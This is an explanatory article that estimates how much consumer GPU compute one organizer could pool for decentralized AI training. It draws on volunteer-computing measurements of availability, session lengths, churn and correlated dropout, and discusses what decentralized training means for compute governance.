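# Pooling consumer GPUs for AI training: availability, dropout and recruitment

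## From installed graphics cards to usable training compute

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once. Manufacturers first built GPUs to draw video game graphics, but neural networks use the same kind of arithmetic, and AI companies now train their largest models on tens of thousands of data-centre GPUs at a time. Consumer GPUs, the graphics cards sold for personal computers, are smaller chips of the same kind, and a great many are in private homes. Some startups hope to connect these cards over the internet to train large AI models. How many of the world's consumer GPUs could one organizer (a person, company, network or state) have training one model at the same time?

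The size of the starting pool, before any owners are recruited, depends on which GPUs are counted. Jon Peddie Research's *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026) puts shipments of add-in boards, the separate cards that plug into a desktop computer, at 11.2 million for the third quarter of 2026. Wccftech's *Sluggish PC Segment Sees Discrete GPUs Decline By 0.6%* (2026) reports that the same analysts forecast an installed base of 183 million boards by 2029, or about four years of sales at the current pace. GraphicSpeak's *JPR releases Q1’26 Market Watch report* (2026) gives their forecast for PC GPUs of every kind as 3 billion. Most of these are graphics circuits inside ordinary processors, which can run a display but are of little use for training a large model. Counting them can therefore make the pool look about sixteen times larger than counting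 only add-in boards.

### Independent tasks and training

People have lent their home computers to science without pay for decades, a practice called volunteer computing. In April 2020, more than 700,000 volunteers gave the protein-simulation project Folding@home 2.43 exaFLOPS, or 2.43 × 10^18 calculations per second. *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) cites this figure as a sign of how much computing power volunteers can supply. The arrangement works because the problem can be split into independent pieces. A home computer downloads a piece, works on it and sends back the answer. If the owner switches off for good, the server gives the same piece to somebody else.

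Volunteer projects favour small, independent tasks because most volunteers' computers are available only part of the time, their hardware varies, and their internet connections are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a supercomputer (Ryabinin and Gusev, 2020, *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*). Machine learning can sometimes be divided this way. The volunteer project MLC@Home used 8,000 computers to train more than 750,000 neural networks, but each network was small and separate from the others (*MLDS*, 2021).

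Training one large model is a different kind of job because each step depends on the previous one. A model consists of a long list of numbers called weights. In each training step, the computers run a batch of text through the model, measure how wrong its predictions were, and calculate a gradient, which gives the change to each weight that would reduce the error. They adjust the weights accordingly, and the next step starts from the adjusted weights, so step 1,001 can't begin until step 1,000 is finished. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, puts the number of steps for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, at about 235,000. The weights must stay closely synchronized across the machines throughout those steps. Diskin and colleagues point out that training a single model offers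 no natural way to restart a failed job.

### Splitting the data and splitting the model

The most common way to share the work is data parallelism. Every machine holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own slice of the batch. The machines then average their gradients in an operation called all-reduce and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. Some methods average the weights instead. The whole model has to fit in each machine's memory, and at every step each machine sends and receives an amount of data about as large as the model.

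Model parallelism splits the model instead. In its pipeline form, one machine holds the first few layers and the next machine holds the next few. Intermediate results pass forward through the machines, and error signals pass back. A graphics card too small for the whole model can hold part of it. Traffic now runs between neighbouring machines, but it is still heavy. For a model of about 8 billion parameters (weights), Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the traffic at 671 megabits per boundary between machines for one 4,096-token stretch of text, which takes more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second connection.

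Data centres can do all this because they have very fast links, identical chips and a stable stock of hardware under one owner, as Avraham and colleagues set out. Pooled home computers have none of these. An ordinary all-reduce cannot finish until every machine has sent its data, so the whole group runs at the pace of its slowest machine. If a machine disappears partway through, the others wait until the operation times out and the whole job aborts.

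Epoch AI takes 60 megabits per second as a typical upload speed for a home connection. At that speed, sending 671 billion 32-bit numbers and receiving the average back takes about eight days, so 235,000 such exchanges would take about 5,000 years.

Low-communication methods removed most of this obstacle by having each machine train alone for a while. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each machine takes up to 500 steps on its own data. The machines then average the changes in their weights and start again from a common point. Exchanging once every 500 steps cuts the 5,000 years to about ten. Compressing what the machines send cuts the time by another large factor but somewhat reduces the quality of the result.

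Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, combined long solo stretches with heavy compression to train a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet links. Their participants computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, which kept the chips busy roughly 94.5% of the time. Each participant brought at least eight B200 data-centre GPUs, though, so the run is good evidence about internet connections and says little about home computers. (The Pluralis-8B run of 2026, in which gaming cards were the majority of contributed machines, came closer.)

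Training also no longer requires every participant to join every exchange. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google, a central synchronizer merges the updates it has received, provided enough copies of the model have sent them, and a stalled copy picks up the changes when it returns. The copies in that work run on data-centre clusters, but stalled copies are a worse problem on a home network.

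### The stages of loss

If slow connections no longer rule the idea out, the question becomes how many machines are left after each reason for losing them.

The installed base is all the consumer GPUs in working computers at a given date. A host is a participating computer, however many cards it holds, and an eligible host is one whose memory, connection and location meet the run's entry requirements. Location matters because distance adds delay and because some networks and regions restrict connections. A recruited host is one whose owner has installed the software and agreed to take part. Owners may still turn their computers off at night or play games on them, so each recruited host has an availability fraction, the share of real time in which it is switched on and free to compute for the project. An available host is usefully working unless it is still downloading the current weights,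 its update arrives too late, or the organizer rejects the update as faulty.

The first three losses multiply:

simultaneous share = eligible fraction × recruited fraction × availability fraction

The simultaneous share is the fraction of the installed base that one organizer has computing at the same moment. Multiplying the fractions for each stage gives this share exactly only if each fraction is measured on the GPUs left after the previous stage. The recruited fraction must therefore be a share of eligible GPUs, and the availability fraction must describe the recruited machines. The existing measurements, however, come from projects with different kinds of participants. For example, applying availability measured on office computers to gaming machines would give too high an estimate if the owners of the best cards also play the most. Errors also multiply, so if three fractions could each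 be wrong by a factor of three, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction.

The identity also shows where an organizer has room to grow. Availability cannot exceed 100%, so if hosts are free a third of the time, persuading owners to leave them on can at most triple the usable compute. If the organizer has recruited only one eligible owner in a thousand, recruiting the rest could in theory increase it a thousandfold.

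A count of GPUs is not yet an amount of computing, and for that two more factors come in:

useful compute = installed base × simultaneous share × speed per GPU × training efficiency

Speed is how many calculations the average participating card can do per second. Training efficiency is the progress a run makes, as a fraction of what the same computing power would achieve in a data centre. Waiting for the network lowers efficiency, as does work that never enters the model. Training copies of the model separately also lowers it, because they learn somewhat less from the same amount of computation. Epoch AI interprets earlier DiLoCo experiments as showing that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute. Extending that trend, it estimates that a run with 10,000 copies would need six times the computation of a centralised one. Epoch AI itself calls this extrapolation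 from eight copies to 10,000 naive.

### Participants, active machines and machines at work

Announcements about distributed projects tend to conflate the number of people who ever joined, the number of machines active on a given day and the number computing at one moment. In a hypothetical world with 100 million consumer GPUs, 20 million are eligible for a training run that lasts 100 days. Over the run, 200,000 owners join with one card each and stay for an average of 20 days, so 40,000 machines are active on a typical day. If each is free for six hours a day, about 10,000 are computing at any one moment. The organizer can truthfully announce 200,000 participants when only a twentieth as many machines are computing.

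By the identity, the simultaneous share here is 20% × 0.2% × 25%, or 0.01% of the installed base. The 0.2% is based on the 40,000 machines enrolled on the day in question. Using the cumulative total of 200,000 instead makes the answer five times too high, an easy mistake because projects usually publish the cumulative figure.

Measured gaps are smaller in the few runs that report all the numbers. Diskin and colleagues trained a Bengali language model with 40 volunteers over eight days. The volunteers contributed 91 devices, some of them free cloud machines rather than home computers. For most of the run, between 15 and 35 devices were active at once, depending on the local time. An organizer who needs a minimum number of machines at every hour has to plan for the low point rather than the daily average.

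For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues count at least 70 participants over the whole run. On average, 24.4 were active at each step and 16.9 contributed work that went into the model. The 16.9 figure is the relevant one for estimating useful compute. The gap between the two averages was partly deliberate. The system accepted at most 20 contributions per round and kept a few extra participants running so that a replacement was ready when somebody dropped out. It also filtered out updates that looked poor or copied.

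### Why regulators have a stake in the answer

Large-scale training has so far been hard to hide because it happens in big data centres that belong to a few companies. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, say this concentration makes centralised training an attractive lever for governance. Many proposals for monitoring or stopping large runs assume that training is concentrated in this way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption "increasingly fragile" and warns that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling.

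In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz call fears about decentralized training overstated, because only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even if they spread the work over many sites. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, argues in the same article that the internet is too slow and unreliable for frontier training on ordinary computers. His objection is weaker now that a 72-billion-parameter model has been trained over ordinary internet links, although that model is still far from the frontier.

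The argument from ownership is stronger, but it concerns companies with many data centres. A pool of home graphics cards would have no short list of owners for a government to watch. Such a pool would not matter if nobody could gather enough cards at once, but there is little evidence on whether anyone could. Epoch AI does not expect bandwidth to be the limit, but doubts that decentralised projects will amass frontier amounts of compute this decade. Kryś and colleagues say the governance debate still needs a precise estimate of the computing power that consumer GPUs could supply.

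## What fraction of the time a volunteered machine can compute

"Uptime" for a home computer can mean the time it is switched on, the time it is connected to the internet, the time its owner's settings allow a project to compute, or the time its chips are free of the owner's own work. At nine in the evening, a gaming PC may be on and connected but unavailable for training because its owner is playing. At four in the morning, nobody needs the graphics card, but the machine may be off or asleep. Because training requires all four conditions at once, a figure for any one of them overstates the availability fraction.

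### The SETI@home measurements of 2006

The largest set of measurements comes from SETI@home, a volunteer project that searched radio-telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations. The measurements cover 331,785 hosts that were taking part in February 2006. The software on each host recorded when it was running, what limits the owner had set, and the host's speed, memory, disk space and network throughput.

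On average, the hosts were on 81% of the time. While on, they had an internet connection 83% of the time and permission to compute 84% of the time. A running task got 89.9% of the processor, and other programs took the rest. Leaving the connection aside for a moment, the losses multiply:

0.81 × 0.84 × 0.899 ≈ 0.61

An average volunteered computer therefore did about 61% of the computing it could have done by running at full speed all the time. This estimate treats the three averages as independent. If the owners who leave their machines on also set the fewest limits, the true figure is a little higher. The availability fraction is 0.81 × 0.84, or about 0.68. It excludes the 0.899 because that factor reflects lost speed on machines that are already computing.

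SETI@home's tasks ran offline, so it could mostly ignore whether a machine was connected, but a training run can't. If connections failed at random, the 0.68 would fall to 0.56. That reduction has probably shrunk a great deal since 2006. Urban and Roth's *Energy Consumption of Consumer Electronics in U.S. Homes in 2024* treats home internet gateways as running every hour of the year. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo also let a machine keep training through a short outage if it reconnects in time for the next exchange.

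### Which deductions apply to training

Deducting for duplicate checking and sharing lowers the 2006 figure from 0.61 to 0.28. In duplicate checking, a project sends the same task to more than one computer to catch wrong answers. In sharing, volunteers divide their machine's time among several projects, as many do. If every task went to exactly two computers, duplication alone would lower the figure to about 0.31, and sharing would account for the further drop to 0.28.

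Neither deduction measures how long a machine is free, and duplicate checking now takes much less computing than it did then. David Anderson, who led the development of BOINC, the software that most volunteer projects run on, describes the newer method in *BOINC* (2019). The server counts how many answers in a row each host has got right. Once the count passes a threshold, the server double-checks that host only occasionally, and less often as the count grows. This cuts the total computing per job from at least twice that of a single run to nearly that of a single run.

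A training run must also guard against bad contributions, but it can filter them, as the Covenant-72B run did, without computing everything twice. Exact duplication would also be awkward on a mixed pool of graphics cards. Anderson notes that two computers can return different but equally valid results because their arithmetic hardware and mathematical libraries differ slightly. For sensitive calculations, BOINC sends the copies only to machines of the same type, and a training run could do the same for spot checks. The extra computation for those checks belongs under training efficiency.

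Whether a machine is shared with other work depends on what its owner agrees to. An organizer can require that the machine do nothing else while it is enrolled, and would have reason to, since the model has to stay in the card's memory. An owner who wants to split the week between two projects would then be away half the time. For training, a fraction between 0.61 and 0.68 is therefore a better starting point than 0.28, at least for volunteers like those of 2006.

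### Later measurements of volunteers

A later BOINC study, *On Correlated Availability in Internet-Distributed Systems* (2008), measured availability more directly. Kondo, Andrzejak and Anderson modified the BOINC software to log each time a host's processor became available or unavailable. They collected logs from 112,268 hosts between April 2007 and February 2008, about 81% of them in homes. Hosts were available 62% of the time on average, with a median of 67%.

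Anderson (2011), in *The Limits of Volunteer Computing*, gives an average availability of 65% for a population of 800,000 computers. The figure is one line on a slide, with no explanation of how it was measured. His 2019 paper says that desktops are available about 60% of the time, but it cites research from 2011 and 2012 rather than a new measurement.

The agreement between these figures is less reassuring than it seems because they all come from the same system, cover only people who chose to install volunteer-computing software, and are not recent. They do establish that 60% to 70% was normal for processors in that group.

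Availability also varied widely around the average. In the data from Kondo and colleagues, more than 40% of hosts were available at least 80% of the time, and the rest were spread almost evenly between 0% and 80%. Hosts that were available 55% of the time or less supplied only about a fifth of the computing, although that distribution implies they made up roughly two-fifths of the machines. An organizer could exclude them all and keep four-fifths of the compute, with far fewer arrivals and departures to manage. Fast machines were no more or less available than slow ones, so this rule would not have excluded fast machines disproportionately.

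Availability also varied by time of day. In the time zone that includes France, Germany, Italy and Spain, availability between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m. was about 20% below its peak. In the zone that includes the eastern United States, it dipped slightly during working hours. Kondo and colleagues suggest that Europeans tended to switch their computers off at night while Americans left them on. A pool drawn from many time zones would even out some of this variation, but its machines would be farther apart.

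### Do the figures carry over to gaming PCs?

These measurements may not hold for volunteered GPUs today. The 2006 sample included only hosts that had recently finished work, the measurements cover CPUs rather than GPUs, and home computers now go to sleep more readily than they did in 2006.

The sampling rule excludes people who installed the software but later stopped using it. This is mostly harmless for the availability fraction, as long as the recruited fraction also excludes them. Volunteers quitting is a separate loss. But a host that is rarely on is less likely to have finished any work recently, so the sample probably overrepresents machines that are always running.

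SETI@home volunteers were unusual in how long they left their computers on. Desroches, Fuchs and colleagues (2014), in *Computer usage and national energy consumption*, metered home computers in the San Francisco Bay Area in the summer and autumn of 2012. The 45 desktops were on for an average of 7.3 hours a day, and half of them for 4.2 hours or less. The SETI@home figure of 81% is equivalent to more than 19 hours a day. Perhaps people who left their computers on were more likely to volunteer, or perhaps volunteering led them to leave the computers on. Either way, availability would probably fall if an organizer recruited beyond the enthusiasts, unless the terms of joining included leaving the machine on.

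The difference between processors and graphics cards matters more. BOINC runs processor tasks at the lowest priority, so they use only the capacity the owner's programs leave free, and the owner hardly notices. This is how a task could get 89.9% of a processor on a machine somebody was using. According to Anderson, GPU tasks run poorly at low priority, so BOINC runs them at normal priority, where they compete with the owner's work on more equal terms. A game needs most of the card's computing power and much of its memory, and a training task that holds several gigabytes of weights would interfere with it, so the time an owner spends playing is best counted as unavailable for training.

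A study for the California Energy Commission (2019) sorted PC gamers into types, from light users, who play about 30 minutes a day, to extreme users, who play for seven hours on a desktop. Light users were the most common type among owners of entry-level machines, while owners of mid-range and high-end machines played more. The cards an organizer most wants are thus the ones their owners use most, but these owners' computers also spend less time asleep or off, which offsets some of the computing time lost to gaming.

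Sleep settings are a fairly small problem. Urban and Roth surveyed about 2,000 US households in late 2024 and used the answers to model a year of use for the average home desktop. Per day, their figures come to 4.0 hours in active use, 12.7 hours on but idle, 3.3 hours asleep and 4.0 hours off. The average desktop is therefore on for almost 17 hours a day and asleep for only about 14% of the time. Software that keeps a computer awake while it has work to do could recover most of the sleeping hours.

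This is much more favourable than the 7.3 hours that Desroches and colleagues metered, and the two results are hard to reconcile. Meters are more reliable than memory, and Urban and Roth themselves would prefer long metering campaigns to surveys. But the metered sample was only 45 desktops in one metropolitan area, the mean has a margin of error of about two hours either way, and the data are now 14 years old. Urban and Roth also tried to counter people's tendency to say they switch things off, by asking respondents what state the computer was in when they were the first to use it that day. Neither study singles out gaming PCs, and the gap between their results shows how little is known about idle hours on home machines.

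### Idle cards and offered machines

Promoters of home-GPU networks often start by saying that graphics cards are unused for most of the day. *REACH* (Yu, Du and colleagues, 2025) states that the hundreds of millions of consumer GPUs in personal computers are "often idle for more than 20 hours a day". It cites the 2020 paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, but that paper did not study how people use their graphics cards. *REACH*'s own results come from a simulation, so they provide no evidence of how long the cards are idle.

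The number has some support. In Urban and Roth's model, the average US desktop is out of active use for almost exactly 20 hours a day. It is asleep or switched off for 7.3 of those hours, which leaves 12.7 hours when the computer is on and its card is idle. If the metered desktops of 2012 are more typical, the machine is off or on standby for nearly 17 hours, and the card has no power for almost all of the "idle" time.

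Gamers' own estimates also fall well short of 20 hours. In a 2026 survey by the electricity retailer Payless Power, US gamers reported playing for an average of 13.6 hours a week and leaving their setups idle for 8.1 hours a day. The survey deserves little weight because it includes consoles and a power retailer is a weak source for such figures.

An organizer can use an idle card in a running computer only if its owner offers it. BOINC lets volunteers forbid computing while they are at the machine, at chosen times of day, or above a set level of memory use. A 20-hour figure ignores these limits and the time the computer is switched off, so it is the maximum for an owner who agrees to leave the computer on around the clock. The table compares that case with owners who change nothing.

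| Owner's habits | Hours free per day | Availability fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing; on as long as the average metered desktop of 2012 | at most 7.3 | at most 0.30 |
| Changes nothing; average desktop in the 2024 survey model | 12.7 | 0.53 |
| Leaves the PC on all day and plays for 7 hours | 17 | 0.71 |
| Leaves the PC on all day and plays for 30 minutes | 23.5 | 0.98 |

The top row overestimates the available time because its 7.3 hours include time when the owner is using the computer. The bottom rows also overestimate it, because they assume that the owner never switches off, reboots or quits over the noise and the electricity bill. The 60% to 70% measured among BOINC volunteers falls between these extremes and seems a reasonable guess for gaming PCs with committed owners. For people who install the software but don't otherwise change their habits, 20% to 50% is more likely.

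### When owners take their machines back

Some direct evidence on graphics cards comes from universities where research groups lend each other GPUs that the owner can reclaim at any moment. Jia, Wang and colleagues (*ReclaimNet*, 2026) ran such a scheme for two months on 54 machines in four campus buildings. Many of the machines had consumer cards (RTX 3090s and 4090s). Before they were shared, the GPUs were busy less than 35% of the time.

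The researchers logged 847 departures, but they had triggered 426 of these to test the system. In the other 421, owners took their machines back, about once per machine every eight days. The share of computing time lost depends on how long the owner keeps the machine. It would be about 4% at eight hours each time and about 13% at a full day, so reclaiming causes a modest loss on computers that stay on anyway.

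The timing of departures is a bigger problem, because the 42% that came without notice clustered around lunch (11:30 to 13:00) and early evening (17:30 to 20:00). At the peaks they were up to six times as frequent as in quiet hours, and as many as seven machines left at once. Owners of home GPUs would probably also leave at similar times, since people in one time zone tend to play games on the same evenings. They would also reclaim their cards much more often than once every eight days, since 54% of gamers in the Payless Power survey said they play every day.

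In an earlier campus trial, described in *GPUnion*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) connected 11 GPU servers, most of them workstations with a single RTX 3090, and average utilisation rose from 34% to 67% over six weeks. Borrowed work thus filled about half of the time the cards had been idle. These were laboratory machines, though, on a fast local network among colleagues. The trial did not measure how often owners interrupt, because Li and colleagues simulated the interruptions, at 0.5 to 3.2 per machine per day. That is roughly 4 to 25 times the rate at which owners in the later trial took their machines back. For a gaming PC whose owner plays most evenings, the lower end of the simulated range may be closer to the true rate than the one measured in the later trial.

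## How long machines stay online before dropping out

Suppose two gaming PCs are each available for training 60% of the time. The first is available for one 14.4-hour stretch each day, while its owner sleeps and works, and the second for 36 minutes of every hour. Each time a PC returns, it must download the current weights, which takes about ten minutes for a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters on a 200-megabit-per-second connection. The first PC loses ten minutes a day to this download, or about 1% of its available time. The second downloads the weights 24 times a day and loses 28%. It also leaves work unfinished 24 times as often.

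A session is an unbroken period in which a host is available. *Modeling and Optimizing Availability of Non-Dedicated Resources* (Andrzejak and Kondo, 2012) notes that hosts with the same availability fraction can have average sessions of anything from a few minutes to months. An organizer therefore needs to know how long each session lasts as well as the total time a host is available.

### Measured sessions

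Kondo and colleagues also calculated each host's average session length from their logs. The median host averaged 8 hours, and the mean of these averages was 20 hours. Sessions were about five times as long as those on office computers, although office computers were available for a larger share of the time. Presumably people at work leave their machines on but interrupt sessions more often.

*Discovering Statistical Models of Availability in Large Distributed Systems*, by Javadi, Kondo and colleagues, analyses a longer set of logs, which covers about 230,000 SETI@home hosts from April 2007 to January 2009. The logs contain 102 million sessions and about 57,800 years of processor time, so the average session lasted just under five hours. That is much less than 20 hours because hosts with short sessions have many more of them, which lowers an average taken over sessions rather than hosts.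 BOINC also ran a speed test every five days that cut long sessions in two in the raw logs, so the researchers had to rejoin the pieces.

Javadi and colleagues then tested whether hosts came and went at random. Of the 168,751 hosts with enough data to test, 21% passed three tests for randomness on both their sessions and the gaps between them. On these hosts, the length of one session does not help predict the length of the next. The group's earlier paper, *Mining for Statistical Models of Availability in Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, reported 34% because it tested only the sessions.

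The random hosts fell into six groups. In the table, the availability fraction is the mean session length divided by the sum of the mean session length and the mean gap length.

| Share of random hosts | Mean session (hours) | Mean gap (hours) | Availability fraction | Share of available time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 4.6 | 13.2 | 0.26 | 34% |
| 9% | 15.6 | 11.9 | 0.57 | 11% |
| 9% | 30.5 | 11.9 | 0.72 | 16% |
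| 11% | 51.7 | 11.4 | 0.82 | 25% |
| 4% | 90.2 | 17.4 | 0.84 | 13% |
| 0.4% | 132.7 | 12.2 | 0.92 | 1% |

The gaps between sessions are similar in all six groups, so the groups differ mainly in how long a host stays online. Two-thirds of the random hosts are in the group with the shortest sessions. The availability fraction for random hosts averages about 0.42 across all six groups, well below the 0.62 that Kondo and colleagues found for volunteers in general.

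Javadi and colleagues found that time zone, processor speed and whether the computer was at home, at work or at school did not explain the groups. An organizer would therefore have to watch each host for a while to tell whether it belonged to one of the better groups.

### New sessions and long sessions

For the random hosts taken together, the best fit was a Weibull distribution, a curve that engineers often use for the lifetimes of machine parts. It gives the share of sessions that last longer than *t* hours:

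S(t) = exp[−(t / 2.964)^0.393]

The scale, 2.964, stretches the curve along the time axis. The shape, 0.393, is below 1, which means that the risk of a session ending falls as the session gets older. A shape of 1 would mean a constant risk.

Javadi and colleagues give no unit next to the scale, but their other figures show that it is hours. They fitted most of the six groups with gamma distributions, for which the mean is the shape times the scale. For one group that comes to 0.289 × 311.7 ≈ 90.1, and they separately list the group's mean session as 90.22 hours. The typical session lengths are then:

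median = 2.964 × (ln 2)^(1/0.393) ≈ 1.2 hours

mean = 2.964 × Γ(1 + 1/0.393) ≈ 10.3 hours

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The mean is almost nine times the median because a few sessions last for days or weeks.

By this curve, 48% of sessions end within the first hour, but a machine that has already been on for 24 hours has less than a 4% chance of leaving in the next hour. Part of this decline occurs because the machines still on after a day are mostly ones that habitually stay on. Wingstrom and Casanova (2008), in *Probabilistic Allocation of Tasks on Desktop Grids*, assigned tasks to hosts using a formula for the chance that a host leaves during a task, given how long it has already been on.

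Most sessions are short, but most of the available time is in long ones. Among the random hosts, the shortest 80% of sessions account for only about 10% of the available time. For example, a PC with nine one-hour sessions and one 21-hour session spends 21 of its 30 available hours in the long one, so someone who checks on it at a random moment when it is available will probably find it in that session. For the same reason, about 90% of the random hosts online at a given moment are in one of the longest 20% of sessions.

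The chance that a machine found online at a random moment stays online for at least *t* more hours is the area under S beyond *t* divided by the mean session length. For 24 hours, this chance is about 48%, compared with about 10% for a session that has just begun.

This suggests requiring a host to be free for an hour before it joins the run. The organizer would avoid 48% of all departures and lose only about 6% of the available time. The host can download the weights during that hour.

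Javadi and Matawie (2017), in *Modeling of Correlated Resources Availability in Distributed Computing Systems*, found a similar imbalance in the other 79% of the tested hosts, whose behaviour was not random. The shortest 90% of these hosts' sessions made up about 20% of the available time. Long sessions also tended to follow long sessions, so the lengths of a machine's recent sessions help predict how long it will stay online next.

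Graphics cards may not match the very long sessions seen with processors, because they are unavailable for training while the owner plays games. If the owner plays every evening, no session can last much longer than 20 hours, even on a computer that is never switched off.

### Keeping 10,000 machines online

In a large pool, individual arrivals and departures mostly cancel out. Suppose every recruited host is available 61% of the time, near the bottom of the range for volunteers, and that hosts come and go independently. Out of *n* recruited hosts, the number online averages 0.61*n*, with a standard deviation of √(*n* × 0.61 × 0.39). To have at least 10,000 online with 99% confidence, the average must be 2.33 standard deviations above 10,000:

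0.61n − 2.33 × √(0.238n) = 10,000, so n ≈ 16,640

On average, 16,393 hosts would be enough, so the safety margin is only about 250 hosts, or 1.5%. Small pools need a proportionally much larger margin. An organizer who wants ten machines online would have to recruit about 25, although 16 or 17 would be enough on average.

The 99% applies to any one moment, so the pool would fall short for a little under two hours a week. About 300 more hosts would make a shortfall extremely rare, as long as the hosts are independent.

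All this assumes that any 10,000 machines will do. Keeping the same 10,000 online for a week is practically impossible. By the Weibull curve, a machine online now has about an 8.6% chance of staying online for the next seven days, so about 860 of the 10,000 would remain. For a 99% chance of keeping all 10,000, each machine's weekly risk of dropping out would have to be no more than one in a million. Even small groups often lose a machine. Andrzejak and Kondo calculate that if each host has a 20% chance of dropping out within two hours, the chance of losing at least one is 59% with four hosts and 97% with 16.

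A training run on home computers must therefore tolerate churn, the continual replacement of machines that leave. *Go With The Flow* (2025), for example, presents training software that reroutes work to other machines when one leaves. In a steady pool, the number of departures per hour is the number of machines online divided by the average session length in hours. With the random hosts' average of 10.3 hours, a pool of 10,000 machines would have about 970 departures an hour and as many arrivals. With the five-hour average for all hosts, it would have about 2,000 departures an hour.

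Those rates are probably too high for training. BOINC ended a session whenever the owner's settings required it to pause, and a training program could sometimes wait out a short pause with the weights still in memory.

The Pluralis-8B run had slower churn. Avraham and colleagues recorded 669 joins and 607 departures, counting a machine again each time it came back, which implies that about 62 machines were connected at the end. After a first wave, between a few and a few dozen machines joined per day to replace those that had left. That is less than one replacement per machine per day, compared with the 2.3 implied by the Weibull average. Even so, if the run had about 62 places throughout, each lost its machine about ten times on average. The turnover also changed the mix of hardware, with the RTX 4090's share of the machines falling from about 32% in late May to about 9% by late June.

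### Machines that leave together

The margin of 250 hosts is valid only if machines drop out independently of one another, and they don't. Owners in one country go to bed at similar times. A power cut or an internet provider fault disconnects a whole area, an operating-system update restarts many computers on the same night, and a popular new game can occupy thousands of graphics cards on its release day. Recruiting more machines of the same kind doesn't average these events out, because the new machines drop out at the same time.

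A weak connection between hosts is enough to matter. If *p* is the availability fraction and every pair of hosts has a correlation of ρ (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always come and go together), the standard deviation of the number online is:

√(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ])

The standard deviation of the number online is about 63 machines for 16,640 independent hosts, but about 810 if the correlation between hosts is just 0.01. Keeping 10,000 online with 99% confidence then takes about 20,150 recruited hosts, and the safety margin grows from about 250 extra hosts to more than 3,700. The 0.01 is illustrative rather than measured. The calculation also assumes that shared changes in availability follow a bell curve, and rare events such as a large outage could be far worse than it predicts.

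Daily cycles are easier to plan for. If a pool averaged 61% availability and had the European volunteers' 20% dip at night, availability would be about 66% by day and 53% during the nine night hours. The organizer would need to recruit about 19,300 hosts to keep 10,000 online through the night.

Kondo and colleagues sorted about 50,000 volunteer hosts by the hours of the week when they were usually free, and found that only 12% had a regular daily pattern. The other 88% were either free almost all the time or not dependably free at any hour. Gaming PCs would probably have a stronger daily pattern because of evening play.

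Surges that don't come every day are harder to plan for. In the campus trial by Jia and colleagues, owners took back their GPUs at 1.7 times the usual rate during a two-week period that included the end-of-semester deadlines. The researchers' software detected the new rate within 18 minutes, and the work lost stayed within 7% of the usual amount. But that increase was moderate and spread over two weeks, whereas a game release or a faulty update could remove a larger share of a home network in an evening. The Pluralis-8B run also had a mass departure. An organizer can at least stagger its own software updates to avoid interrupting every host at once.

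Choosing how many spare machines to hold for such events is mostly guesswork. Andrzejak and Kondo wrote in 2012 that models of how hosts' behaviour depends on one another had not yet been studied empirically.

### Choosing machines that will stay

An organizer can reduce churn by picking hosts with good records. In *Ensuring Collective Availability in Volatile Resource Pools Via Forecasting*, Andrzejak, Kondo and Anderson (2008) tested how well this works on more than 48,000 SETI@home hosts. They wanted at least a required number of machines in a group to stay online throughout a set period, which they called collective availability. They used a simple program to predict, from 30 days of each host's history, whether the host would be free for the next four hours without a break. They then drew random groups from the hosts predicted to stay free and checked them against about two weeks of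 later logs.

The study split the hosts into two halves by how often they switched between available and unavailable, dividing them at about 7.5 switches a week. In the steadier half, 35% spare machines gave a 95% success rate for groups of up to 1,024, so an organizer would start with about 1,380 machines to have a 95% chance of keeping 1,024 for four hours. In the less steady half, the organizer would need more than 45% spares, and only the groups of 256 and 1,024 reached 95%.

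These margins are much larger than the 1.5% in the independent calculation, mainly because each host had to stay for all four hours and no newcomer could replace one that left. The trials used real logs, so they also include any joint departures that happened in those two weeks. The spares are in addition to the recruited machines that are offline, because the program chose only among hosts it predicted would be free.

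To keep a group going for longer, the organizer can repeat the selection every four hours. Andrzejak and colleagues found that less than 2.4% of the steadier hosts and about 11.5% of the others needed replacing each time. For a pool of 10,000, that is about 60 replacements an hour for the steadier hosts and 290 for the others, compared with 970 in the calculation without selection. Over a week, the total would still reach about 10,000 replacements for the steadier hosts and nearly 50,000 for the others.

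*Exploiting Non-Dedicated Resources for Cloud Computing* (Andrzejak, Kondo and Anderson, 2010) proposed another way to steady a group, which is to mix in rented servers. In one example, a customer wants 50 machines to last four hours with 96% probability. The organizer can supply 62 volunteered machines, of which about 10% drop out every four hours. Renting 43 servers, for $4.30 an hour at the time, cuts the dropout rate to 1%, but then the servers do most of the work and there is little reason to involve volunteers.

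Andrzejak and Kondo say that predicting an individual host's availability more than one day ahead is usually not feasible, except for a small class of hosts with very regular availability patterns. Groups may be easier to predict. In *Long-term availability prediction for groups of volunteer resources*, Lázaro, Kondo and Marquès (2012) used weekly patterns to predict whether a group would stay available for a relatively long time, and reported lower communication overhead than with short-term prediction.

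A host that has been highly available in the past can still become unavailable for long periods. Kondo and colleagues simulated a job whose tasks had to wait for one another every ten minutes, and chose the hosts that had been available most over the previous two months. Once the job used 300 hosts, one that was unavailable for almost the whole test week held up all the others. Choosing hosts with similar weekly availability patterns and similar speeds excluded that host, and the job often finished in a tenth of the time or less.

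## What dropout costs a training run

When a volunteer switches off a computer during a SETI@home task, the project loses that one task. A machine that leaves a training run also slows the machines that remain, by an amount that depends on what it was doing.

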